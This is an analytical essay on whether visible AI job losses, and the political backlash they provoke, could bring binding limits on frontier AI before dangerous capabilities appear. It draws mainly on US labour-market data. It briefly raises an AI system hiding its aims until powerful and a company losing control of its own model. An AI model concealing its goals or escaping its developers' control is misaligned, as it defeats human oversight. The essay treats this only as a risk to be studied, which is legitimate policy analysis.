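# Whether visible AI job losses will arrive before dangerous frontier AI capabilities

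## Defining the events and the order that matters

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Many AI researchers think that coming models could cause or enable catastrophes, and some of them want governments to slow the work down. One hope is that AI will cause job losses, which will anger voters and lead governments to restrain the companies responsible. This can only work if the job losses and the resulting laws come before the most dangerous models. A law that takes effect later may help workers a good deal but do very little to prevent a catastrophe.

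Job losses are a much more tangible political issue than the risk of a future catastrophe. As Leicht points out in *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, people notice when they or their friends lose work, the news covers unemployment figures heavily, and voters' sense of their own job security affects how they vote. Parties also have long practice at promising to protect jobs. Some campaigners already use job losses to introduce catastrophic risk. PauseAI, a group that wants to pause the most dangerous AI development, begins its campaign page *AI is not just coming for your job* with lawyers, teachers and drivers losing their work, then moves on to human extinction. The group is building coalitions with unions and demands binding limits on frontier development.

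Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, develop this hope into a strategy. They start from a proposal by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who argue that humanity may need a permanent ban on advanced AI research and that its supporters could use AI accidents as warning shots to win it. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that accidents will be enough. A near-catastrophe may come too late for anyone to react, and there may be no warning at all if a system hides its aims until it is powerful. A company can also present a small accident as a glitch that its engineers will fix, but mass job loss is harder to explain away.

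So they propose using the unrest that rapid automation would cause. In their scenario, AI replaces workers faster than they can retrain, and unemployment and anger follow. Unions demand restrictions, perhaps joined by small businesses and employers' organisations that also stand to lose. Labour movements are far larger than AI safety groups and better placed to coordinate across borders, so they can press many governments at once for an enforceable international ban on frontier research. Workers want to freeze AI at a level where it cannot threaten their jobs any further, which would also protect against catastrophe if that level is below the one at which AI threatens everybody's survival.

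The automation has to be fast to provoke a reaction. If it is gradual, Sterri and Skjelbred expect new kinds of work to absorb some of the displaced workers, governments to placate the rest with small concessions, and many workers to blame themselves for not learning new skills. They concede that letting automation harm workers to provoke a reaction is ethically dubious, though they think it less bad than letting accidents happen for the same purpose.

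They also state the objection that matters most here, which is that the reaction would come too late. Employers face many barriers to automating work, while AI companies face fewer barriers to building a model that could threaten humanity. AI could therefore be dangerous long before it is common enough in workplaces to set off a labour revolt. (Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will want to see profitable products first.)

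Others have reached a similar ordering by comparing how capable AI would have to be in each case. In an older essay, *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*, Karnofsky imagines that AI makes truck drivers unnecessary. More than 3 million Americans would need other work, and he expects them to find it, as people have after earlier rounds of automation. To keep them out of work for good, AI would have to beat them at essentially every task that anyone would pay for, including care work and intricate manual jobs. An AI able to do everything that successful scientists and engineers do might not need either skill, so it could well arrive first. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini judged that large-scale phishing and similar attacks needed models hardly better than those of the time, and that mass unemployment needed considerably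 better ones.

Both comparisons use a very high threshold for job loss, though. Karnofsky explicitly excludes temporary unemployment, but voters may well get angry before job losses become permanent, and a rise of a few percentage points in unemployment could be enough. The "too late" objection is therefore stronger against a theory that depends on mass unemployment than against one that depends only on frightened voters. Nobody can assess the objection without first saying which job losses and which dangers they mean.

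### Exposure, adoption and training

An AI-exposed occupation is one in which AI can do a large share of the tasks, or in which people already use it for them. Exposure does not by itself cause job losses. Adoption means that employers use AI in their ordinary work, and the adoption lag is the time between AI being able to do a task and employers using it widely for that task. Economists and technologists disagree a good deal about this lag. Tawil, in *The AI Labor Debate*, describes one camp that expects adoption to be almost seamless and another that expects unreliable output and the difficulty of reorganising a firm to slow it significantly. Displacement, which may follow adoption, is the loss of jobs, or of openings that would have existed, because AI does the work.

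Frontier training, the very large computation that produces a new frontier model, needs far more hardware than running the model does. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, contrasts the 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips used to train a model with the cluster of only a few needed to run it. Proposals to slow AI therefore usually concentrate on training, which a government has some chance of finding and stopping.

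The order of events is in doubt because widespread job displacement requires thousands of employers to adopt AI and change how they work, whereas one developer can produce a dangerous capability with a single training run. Dangerous capabilities are abilities that could cause or enable catastrophic harm, such as carrying out advanced cyberattacks, helping with biological weapons or automating AI research.

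### Four dates and a test

The dates to estimate are these:

1. The date of visible job loss, *J*. By then displacement is large enough, and enough people blame AI for it, for voters and politicians to act on it.
2. The date of backlash, *B*. By then there is organised public demand for restrictive measures against AI.
3. The date of a binding rule, *R*, when a law or agreement that limits frontier development comes into force.
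4. The threshold date, *T*, when AI passes a slowdown-relevant threshold. Beyond that capability level, slowing development no longer prevents the harm in question, or prevents much less of it.

The policy lag *L* is the time from visible job loss to the binding rule, so *L* = *R* − *J*. Job losses can bring about a slowdown in time only if

*J* + *L* < *T*.

This is the same as requiring that *R* come before *T*. Writing it with the lag separates two quantities that need different evidence. Labour statistics and adoption forecasts bear on *J*, while the record of how quickly governments legislate bears on *L*. The backlash date does not appear in the sum, but it divides the lag into the time people take to organise and the time a government takes to respond.

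Surveys pick up worry long before anyone demands a particular law, so it is easy to date a backlash too early. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, the political scientist Andrew Hall uses "backlash" only for concrete demands for punitive policies, and argues that as of spring 2026 Americans were anxious but were not making such demands.

The binding rule needs an even more careful definition, because anger over jobs could produce many laws that don't slow frontier AI at all. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how politicians in 33 parliaments respond to AI and work, distinguishes investment in the technology, restriction of it, and compensation for the people it harms. Of these, only some kinds of restriction could count as *R*. Hall expects angry voters to ask for measures such as moratoria on AI in particular sectors and a right for workers to refuse automation. Those measures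 limit deployment, the use of AI. Sterri and Skjelbred think a ban on deployment would probably leave research running, funded by patient investors while they worked to get the ban lifted. They want an international rule that covers research, though they would accept a temporary moratorium as a version of it. An international agreement presumably takes longer than a national law, which would lengthen *L* and make the test harder to pass.

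Unions do not necessarily want such a rule either. In April 2026 leaders of several large American unions joined Senator Bernie Sanders, who was pushing for a moratorium on building data centers, in warning about AI and jobs, as Shapero reported in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*. Two months later, at the convention of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, leaders who wanted stronger action on AI made clear they did not support that moratorium, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). A data center moratorium is at best an indirect limit on frontier training, but the episode is evidence against assuming that a labour movement angry about AI will back any measure that slows it.

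The lag need not be a fixed number of years. Leicht thinks parties might turn against AI before large-scale job losses appear, and Sterri and Skjelbred allow that a well-founded expectation of automation could mobilise workers just as actual automation would. If so, *L* could be very short, or even negative. But Barnett expects society to depend more on AI as it spreads through the economy, which raises the immediate cost of restraint. The adoption that puts some people out of work would also give others a reason to resist a slowdown, which could lengthen the lag.

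A slowdown could also happen for reasons unrelated to employment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes that summer's momentum for a slowdown to unsettling leaps in capability, and mentions a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies urged Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. Sanders also cited the danger of machines that humans cannot control when he asked AI chief executives to pause, in a letter that Axios published in *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). A rule adopted for these reasons might arrive in time even if the job-loss test fails, but it would not be evidence that job losses caused it.

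### What counts as job loss

The mildest grade of job loss is a hiring gap, in which employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations falls behind that of young workers in other occupations. Researchers can find one in payroll records even when nobody else has noticed it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) estimate the American gap at 19% but find no evidence of widespread displacement across the economy.

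A rise in unemployment is more serious than a hiring gap, and a hiring gap need not cause one. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop is employed. One who has stopped looking for work is not counted as unemployed, because the official count includes only people actively seeking work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, added back those who said they wanted a job but were not searching, and still found no statistically significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026. The national unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

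The grade that matters most for politics is a rise in unemployment that the public blames on AI. Hall predicts that real backlash will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and there is a clear public story that AI is responsible. Hall admits that the figure is arbitrary. It rests on a rough historical relationship in which the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, so two points could decide a close election. Voters might wrongly blame AI for an ordinary recession, or might fail to connect it with a slow loss of openings that it did cause.

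Only this last grade clearly fits the definition of visible job loss. A hiring gap might qualify if politicians took it up, but a payroll study showing that the gap is widening does not by itself start the policy lag.

### What counts as too late

The earliest threshold for dangerous capabilities is the moment when a dangerous model exists inside a company. Barnett explains why it may already be too late by then to limit training. Developers routinely make many copies of a model while training it, and there is no known way to prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted. Stopping the next training run would not contain the existing model, so governments would have to monitor how people use it and perhaps track every small cluster of chips that could run it.

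Another threshold is wide availability, when many people outside the company can use the dangerous abilities. This could happen if the developer releases the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or if someone steals them. Barnett thinks it very likely that such a model would run on hardware too small for authorities to monitor, so after a public release they could hardly stop anyone from using it.

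The remaining threshold is the automation of AI research, when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Restrictions aimed at human researchers would then become much less effective. Progress could continue by running existing models, without a large new training run that inspectors could detect, and better methods would reduce the computing needed for the next dangerous model. Automation could come before or after wide availability, since a company might use such a system internally and never release it.

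These moments may not be obvious when they come. Barnett warns that people may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. A rule that comes a few months before the best estimate of *T* may therefore still be too late.

A hypothetical example shows how much the order depends on which events are chosen. Suppose a hiring gap appears in year 0, the public blames AI for a rise in unemployment in year 4, and a binding rule follows two years after whichever of these prompts political action. A dangerous model exists inside a company in year 3, its abilities are widely available in year 5, and AI systems do most AI research by year 7. If the hiring gap prompts action, the rule arrives in year 2, before all three AI milestones. If the rise in unemployment does, the rule arrives in year 6, three years after the dangerous model was built, a year after its abilities became widely available,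 and a year before AI systems do most AI research.

The right threshold depends on the harm. If the fear is that criminals will use AI to make biological weapons, visible job losses would have to come before the capability is widely available. If the fear is that a company will lose control of its own model, or that a foreign state will steal it, the job losses would have to come by year 3.

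## Reading the data on entry-level hiring and unemployment

Statistical agencies count jobs, workers and job seekers, but they cannot count displacement because nobody records the openings that employers would have advertised without AI. Economists estimate it by comparing actual employment with a guess at what employment would otherwise have been. They usually base the guess on workers whose occupations AI affects less, or on how fast jobs were growing some years ago, and the estimate depends heavily on which comparison they choose.

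The way jobs disappear also affects how visible the losses are. An employer who wants fewer junior staff can lay some off or stop replacing those who leave, and employment falls by the same amount either way. A layoff puts a specific person out of work on a specific day, and a large round of layoffs makes the news. An unfilled opening mostly affects people who have never worked at the firm and don't know the job would have existed. Economists therefore look separately at hiring and at separations, which include layoffs, resignations and retirements.

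### The payroll study

The most detailed evidence is American and comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, uses only the firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. It counts their full-time employees under 70, who number between 3.5 and 5 million a month. The government's monthly household survey is too small to follow 22- to 25-year-olds in particular kinds of occupation with much precision.

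The researchers identified each worker's occupation using the standard codes that ADP assigns to job titles. About 30% of the records had no title, so the researchers filled these in from the same worker's other months where they could. They then took exposure scores from a 2024 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, rated how susceptible each occupation's tasks were to automation by language models. They used these scores to sort the occupations into fifths, from least to most exposed. Software development and customer service are typical exposed fields.

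Such a score is a judgement about what AI could do. As a check, the researchers ranked the occupations again by how often people asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for help with each occupation's tasks, and found much the same pattern.

Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose only a little less, by about 4%, in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2%, while employment rose in every older group, by as much as 11% for people aged 35 to 40.

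The fall among the young was entirely in exposed occupations. Their employment dropped by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Setting the November 2022 level at 1 for both groups, the exposed group stood at 0.89 in June 2026 and the less exposed group at 1.10:

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

Young workers held 19% fewer jobs in exposed occupations than they would have if their employment there had grown as fast as it did in other occupations. Experienced workers in the exposed occupations had no such shortfall. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 rose by about 10% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations.

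The 19% is the gap between the change in employment in exposed occupations and the change elsewhere, so it does not mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs or that employment fell by 19%. Roughly half of the gap is a fall in exposed occupations, and the other half is growth elsewhere. Some people may also be counted twice, since a graduate who cannot find a programming job and goes to work in a warehouse lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the comparison group.

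Such moves did not fully make up for the decline. Exposed occupations accounted for about 57% of young workers' jobs in November 2022, so an 11% fall there reduced the age group's total employment by about 6%. Growth in the remaining occupations offset a little over 4 percentage points of that, leaving the overall fall of 2%.

The gap is also small relative to the whole labour market, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. Closing it would take extra jobs equal to 21% of the jobs young workers held in exposed occupations in November 2022, or at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21). A shortfall of this size can matter a great deal to one year's graduates and still be hard to detect in national totals.

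Among the youngest workers, employment clearly lags only in the occupations most exposed to AI. In a regression on firms with records back to 2018, the researchers divided occupations into fifths by exposure and compared employment in each with the least exposed fifth. For 22- to 25-year-olds, the second and third fifths were statistically level with it, while the fourth was about 15 percentage points behind and the most exposed was 18 points behind. For people aged 26 to 30, the top two fifths were only 5 or 6 points behind, and for those over 35 there was no statistically significant shortfall.

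How people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic classifies requests to Claude by whether the AI substitutes for the worker's labour or complements it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where substitution is common but did not fall similarly where complementary use is common. In a regression that included both kinds of use, one standard deviation more substitution was associated with about 10 points less employment growth at ages 22 to 25, and the association weakened with each older group. Base pay shows no comparable divergence, so firms appear to be hiring fewer juniors rather than paying them less.

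ADP's sample overrepresents big firms and exposed occupations, and leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period. National surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's data. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace the difference mostly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. They present the 19% figure as a description, not as an estimate of what AI caused. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths roughly halves once they account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees.

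### Comparing 13%, 16% and 19%

The study estimated the decline at 13% in its first version, in August 2025, 16% in the November 2025 version, and 19% in the latest. The first two figures come from a different calculation than the latest, so the three don't establish a steady rise.

As Brynjolfsson and colleagues explained in November 2025, the 16% figure controls for "firm-level shocks", as did the 13% figure. The regression removes whatever affects all of a firm's workers in a given month, so a company that cuts staff across the board does not add to the gap just because many of its workers are in exposed jobs. The 19% figure has no such adjustment and comes directly from the ratio of 0.89 to 1.10. The researchers switched to this ratio because it requires no modelling choices. They also calculated it for July 2025, which allows a like-for-like comparison.

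| Data up to | Adjusted for firm-level shocks | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 13% | 15% |
| September 2025 | 16% | – |
| June 2026 | – | 19% |

Only figures in the same column are comparable, so the gap widened from 15% to 19% in eleven months, not from 13% to 19%. Even the adjusted gap's rise from 13% to 16% in two months looks odd, and some of it probably came from changes in the data or the calculation. The adjusted estimates still point the same way in the 2026 version, but they now vary more with the details of the regression.

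On the simple ratio, the gap widened by a little under half a point a month from November 2022 to July 2025, and by a little over a third of a point a month after that. It is still growing, but with no sign of acceleration. Acceleration would make an early date for visible job loss easier to defend.

Readers also tend to drop the word "relative" when they repeat these estimates. Economists at the Dallas Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, described the first estimate as a 13% decline in young workers' employment since 2022, but the decline was relative to less exposed workers.

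### Fewer hires rather than more layoffs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also measured how often firms hired workers and how often workers left (separations). Since 2022 both rates have fallen at every age and every level of exposure to AI. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, and the gap between those occupations opened in hiring. If firms were dismissing juniors and giving their work to AI, separations in exposed occupations should have risen, or at least fallen by less.

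A general slowdown in hiring could produce part of this pattern without AI. Iscenko and Millet (2026), in a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. Firms stop hiring at all levels of seniority for a year and dismiss nobody. By the end of the year, the 25-year-olds have left the youngest group, ages 22 to 25, and no new 22-year-olds have joined it, so it has shrunk by 25%. Each older group has lost one year-group and gained another, so employment falls only among the youngest workers even though the freeze applied to everyone.

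Workers ageing out of the group is a serious complication, because hiring slowed most in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that firms cut their hiring of young exposed workers by more than the number needed to replace those who age out. They also find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, where exposed and less exposed occupations are more alike in how much they depend on new entrants. This makes it unlikely that ageing out is the full explanation, but it doesn't establish why firms cut hiring.

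In a Cleveland Fed study, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) compared occupations by how far AI's capabilities overlap with their tasks, and followed workers into and out of unemployment. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations with more overlap, especially among young workers. These workers were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not leaving or losing jobs any faster than others.

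Finding work has become harder well beyond the occupations exposed to AI. *Aggregate or Structural?*, a Richmond Fed study by Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), examines the fall since mid-2023 in the rate at which unemployed people find jobs. The fall was steepest for people with stable work histories in highly exposed occupations, but this group is too small to account for the national decline. Less exposed workers contributed about half of it. Something other than AI must be holding back a good deal of hiring, unless AI also affects jobs ranked as less exposed.

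The Dallas Fed economists found that young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell mainly because fewer people moved straight into those jobs from outside the workforce, as many students do when they graduate. Layoffs and low job-finding rates among the unemployed mattered less. This finding and Kaymak's could both be right, although they seem at odds, because official statistics assign unemployed people to an occupation by the last job they held. A graduate who has never had a job is therefore not counted in the unemployment rate for programmers, even if they apply only for programming jobs.

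In a March 2026 working paper described by TechInformed, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory ranked occupations by "observed exposure", a measure based partly on what people use Claude for. They found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations since the release of ChatGPT, but they did find tentative evidence that workers aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in those occupations less often. *AI May Reshape the Labor Market by Eliminating Entry-Level Jobs* (The Intellectualist, 2026) put the fall at about 14% since 2022.

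Early copies of the paper swapped the labels for the most exposed quarter and the group with no exposure on a chart of job starts. Anthropic corrected this on March 8. In October, EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026) still described the result as tentative and gave no newer estimate.

The 14% and 19% figures agree in direction, but their sizes can't be compared, because the first is a fall in the rate at which young people enter exposed jobs and the second is a shortfall in the number who hold them. The evidence on unemployment conflicts. Anthropic found no increase, while the Cleveland Fed found a larger increase in exposed occupations. This could be because the Cleveland study is later, or because it ranks occupations by what AI can do, while Anthropic's ranking gives weight to what people use it for. Either way, the Dallas economists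 described the effect on national unemployment as slight.

### The missing white-collar jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported a much larger number in November: a shortfall of about 1.5 million white-collar jobs in the United States. The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. Their researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 trend in white-collar employment to the present. On that trend the country would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but it has about 31.9 million.

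White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Had the earlier trend continued, white-collar employment would have grown by 800,000, so the total shortfall is about 1.5 million jobs. The researchers think most of the shortfall comes from people who were never hired rather than people who lost their jobs.

The estimate covers workers of every age, so it could in principle reveal displacement that a comparison of young workers would miss. But it measures the gap from a pre-pandemic trend, which is a weaker comparison. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* compares people of the same age over the same years, which removes the effect of anything that hits all young workers equally. Comparing with a past trend doesn't remove such effects. Irwin and Brown note the researchers' warning that higher interest rates and the reversal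 of the pandemic hiring surge may explain some of the gap. A firm that hired too many people in 2021 would have stopped hiring in 2023 even without AI.

Exposed work also looks less bleak in the payroll data. In the ADP sample, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%, while white-collar employment nationally has fallen by about 2% since April 2023. The two figures cover different categories and periods, and ADP's sample includes only firms that survived. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that employment grew faster in these firms than in national statistics. The true trend in exposed employment may well lie between the two.

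Burning Glass and RAISE US also counted job advertisements. In industries that use AI widely, the share of postings for entry-level jobs in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed. These postings are a separate source of modest evidence for the hiring gap, although employers can advertise jobs they have little intention of filling.

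### How unemployment stays low while openings disappear

The national unemployment rate, which stood at 4.0% in November 2026, shows none of this. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reported that the number of unemployed people had fallen from 7.8 million to 6.9 million in a year. Yet employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000.

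A monthly change of 6,000 is too small to mean much in an economy of this size, and healthcare, manufacturing and construction were still growing. The revisions to earlier months matter more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of September's job growth from 60,000 to 3,000 and October's from 165,000 to 144,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quoted one economist who found the jobs report "awesomely strong" and another who found it "shockingly weak". Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, the optimist, thinks employers are adding few jobs because almost everyone who wants a job has one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union sees a "low hire, low fire" economy in which firms keep their staff but hire few new people.

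A shrinking labour force explains much of the puzzle. By Rainey's account, the number of people who had a job or were looking for one fell by about 1 million over the year. The number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million, so the number in work must have stayed almost the same. If the labour force had stayed the same size, with the extra million people looking for work, the unemployment rate would have been a little over 4.5%, about where it was a year earlier.

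Most of that million should not count as hidden victims of AI. As the population ages, more people retire each year, and lower immigration means fewer new workers arrive to replace them. Carbonaro quotes the economist Bill Adams, who says that for these reasons the country now needs to add fewer jobs to maintain full employment. Retirements also make it easier for firms to shrink a department quietly, since a firm that replaces only six of ten retirees cuts four jobs without dismissing anyone.

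But a shortage of workers would normally push up pay, and pay growth is weak. Hourly wages rose by 3.0% over the year, the slowest rate since May 2021, while prices rose by 3.7%. This counts against Weinberg's reading and suggests employers feel little need to compete for staff.

A fall in hiring can also leave unemployment unchanged if separations fall with it. A simple model that ignores people entering and leaving the labour force makes this clear. Let *s* be the share of workers who become unemployed each month and *f* the share of unemployed people who find a job each month. The unemployment rate *u* then settles at

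*u* = *s* / (*s* + *f*).

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of workers become unemployed each month and 24% of the unemployed find work. Unemployment settles at 1/25, or 4%. If firms hire less and only 20% of the unemployed find work each month, the rate rises to about 4.8%. But if workers also hold on to their jobs, and the share who become unemployed each month drops from 1% to 0.83%, the rate returns to 4%. People with jobs are then less likely to become unemployed than before, but those without jobs are worse off because the average search for work has lengthened from just over four months to five.

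The length of time people spend unemployed provides some evidence of this. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that in most age and education groups, a larger share of the unemployed have been searching for six months or more than before the pandemic. Workers with degrees are still less likely than others to be among the long-term unemployed, but the difference is shrinking. Long-term unemployment as a share of the labour force has been stable since August 2025, so this too is a change that the headline figures conceal rather than a growing emergency.

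The official unemployment count misses people who settle for other work or stop searching, but the size of this gap can be overstated. Higher Ed Dive reported that, according to St. Louis Fed researchers, the employment rate of 18- to 24-year-olds fell by more than 2 percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025. Most of the fall appeared as higher unemployment, not as young people leaving the labour force. Young people are a small part of the labour force, so even a clear rise in their unemployment barely moves the national rate. The trend may not have continued into 2026, since Fairlie and Wu found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment that summer.

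### The grade of job loss reached by late 2026

The United States has a hiring gap. Payroll records, worker surveys and job advertisements all point to one, although their estimates of its size differ. Unemployment has not risen nationally, but it may have risen within exposed occupations, if the Cleveland Fed is right and Anthropic's earlier result is out of date.

Visible job loss is still some way off. Reaching Hall's two-point threshold would take about 3.5 million more unemployed people. Even if each of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs meant one job seeker missing from the official count, adding them all would raise the rate by less than one point. The date *J* is therefore still in the future on any definition that requires higher national unemployment. It could come earlier only if politicians acted on the hiring gap itself.

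Layoffs would change the situation faster than a further fall in hiring could, because they add to unemployment at once and it is clear who has lost work. In the ADP data, separations among exposed young workers are still falling. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive evidence that exposed workers with college degrees in California are being laid off at higher rates.

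## Deciding how much of the decline AI caused

Young workers' employment in AI-exposed occupations has fallen about 19% behind their employment elsewhere. AI replacing junior staff would produce this gap, but so would something else that hurt the same occupations after 2022, such as high interest rates. If AI caused the gap, better models will probably widen it, but if interest rates did, the gap is a poor guide to when AI will start putting people out of work.

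### How the comparison works

Researchers usually estimate AI's effect on employment with a method called difference-in-differences. They take the change in employment in occupations exposed to AI and subtract the change in less exposed occupations over the same years.

Suppose two groups of occupations each employ 1,000 young people in 2022:

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 1,020 | 1,000 | 900 |
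| Other occupations | 960 | 1,000 | 1,080 |

Between 2022 and 2026 the exposed occupations lose 100 young workers and the others gain 80. The estimated effect is

−100 − 80 = −180.

This is right only if the exposed occupations would also have gained 80 workers without AI, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Nobody can test it directly, but researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years. From 2020 to 2022, the exposed occupations lost 20 workers while the others gained 40, so the exposed occupations were already falling behind by 30 workers a year. Four more years of that trend would account for 120 of the 180 missing workers, leaving 60 to attribute to AI. A researcher who used only the data from 2022 onwards would therefore overestimate AI's effect by a factor of three.

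Subtracting the old trend can also be a mistake. If exposed firms hired too many people in 2020 and were back to normal by 2022, there was no reason to expect the trend to continue, and something else must explain all 180 missing workers.

The comparison can also fail in ways that are harder to check. A second shock may hit the exposed occupations at about the same time as AI. Displaced workers may take jobs in the comparison group, which inflates the gap. And if AI makes employers everywhere hesitate to hire, employment falls in both groups and the comparison misses the loss they share.

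Exposure scores can also go out of date as firms rewrite jobs. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) used a language model to rate the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. From late 2023 the advertised work became less exposed to AI. About half of the change came from firms advertising fewer highly exposed jobs, and nearly 40% came from changes in the tasks within the same kinds of job. A study that gives each occupation one permanent score misses these changes in tasks.

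### The decline before ChatGPT

Real exposed occupations were losing ground before ChatGPT, much as in the example. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, January 2026, revised October) used monthly unemployment insurance records from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each occupation was claiming benefits. Workers in exposed occupations are normally much less likely to claim than others. Their advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. After the launch, the risk of claiming levelled off in the most exposed occupations. If AI were the main cause, the risk should have kept rising as the models improved and more people used them.

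These records miss many new graduates, who often don't qualify for benefits, so the researchers also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Even before ChatGPT existed, graduates of 2021 and 2022 were entering the most exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. They were also falling behind in well-paid jobs, which suggests a weak market for graduates in general. Frank and colleagues cite a New York Fed study which found that job advertisements in highly exposed occupations also began falling before ChatGPT, at similar rates for junior and senior roles. If AI were replacing juniors first, the junior advertisements should have fallen faster.

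The payroll data behind the 19% figure also show an early decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, rose about 13 percentage points early in the pandemic and peaked in mid-2020. It has since fallen about 30 points. It returned to its 2018 and 2019 level around November 2022 and is now about 17 points below it.

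The exposed occupations lost roughly 0.45 points a month before ChatGPT's release and 0.4 points a month afterwards, so a straight line drawn from mid-2020 would predict today's gap quite well without AI as a factor. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a reversal of the pandemic boom should have stopped once employment was back to normal, yet the decline went on for more than three years. This is a good argument against treating the whole decline as a correction, but it doesn't establish that AI took over as the cause in November 2022. Such an abrupt switch is unlikely because the pace of the decline didn't visibly change at that date.

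It is more plausible that AI began to reduce employment some time after November 2022, since employers had hardly had time to try the technology by then. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) acknowledges that the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 after adjusting for changes in each firm's overall employment. It attributes the earlier decline at least partly to other factors.

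The firm-adjusted estimates are also the least stable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved their data processing for the August 2026 version, and these estimates still pointed towards a decline, but the researchers acknowledge that the results became more sensitive to the choice of specification. The estimates' precision also varies with which sizes of firm the sample includes. The evidence for a 2024 start comes from the earlier version, so it deserves some caution.

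### Four rival explanations

The table gives the payroll study's estimates, in percentage points, of how far young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind those in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026. Each row after the first adjusts for a different rival explanation. The two columns use different sets of firms.

| Adjustment | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
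|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Whether people could do the job from home | 17.3 | 17.1 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote job advertisements and degrees together | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Higher interest rates are the most obvious alternative explanation for the decline. The Federal Reserve raised rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). Iscenko and Millet, in *Looking for the Ladder*, attribute the decline to the resulting slowdown in hiring. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. Frank and colleagues tested this explanation by allowing the effect of AI exposure on unemployment risk to vary with the Fed's rate. When the researchers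 ignored interest rates, exposed occupations appeared to fare much worse after ChatGPT, but the ChatGPT effect was no longer significant once they included rates.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Adjusting for that sensitivity hardly changes their estimate, and the gap kept widening after rates started to fall.

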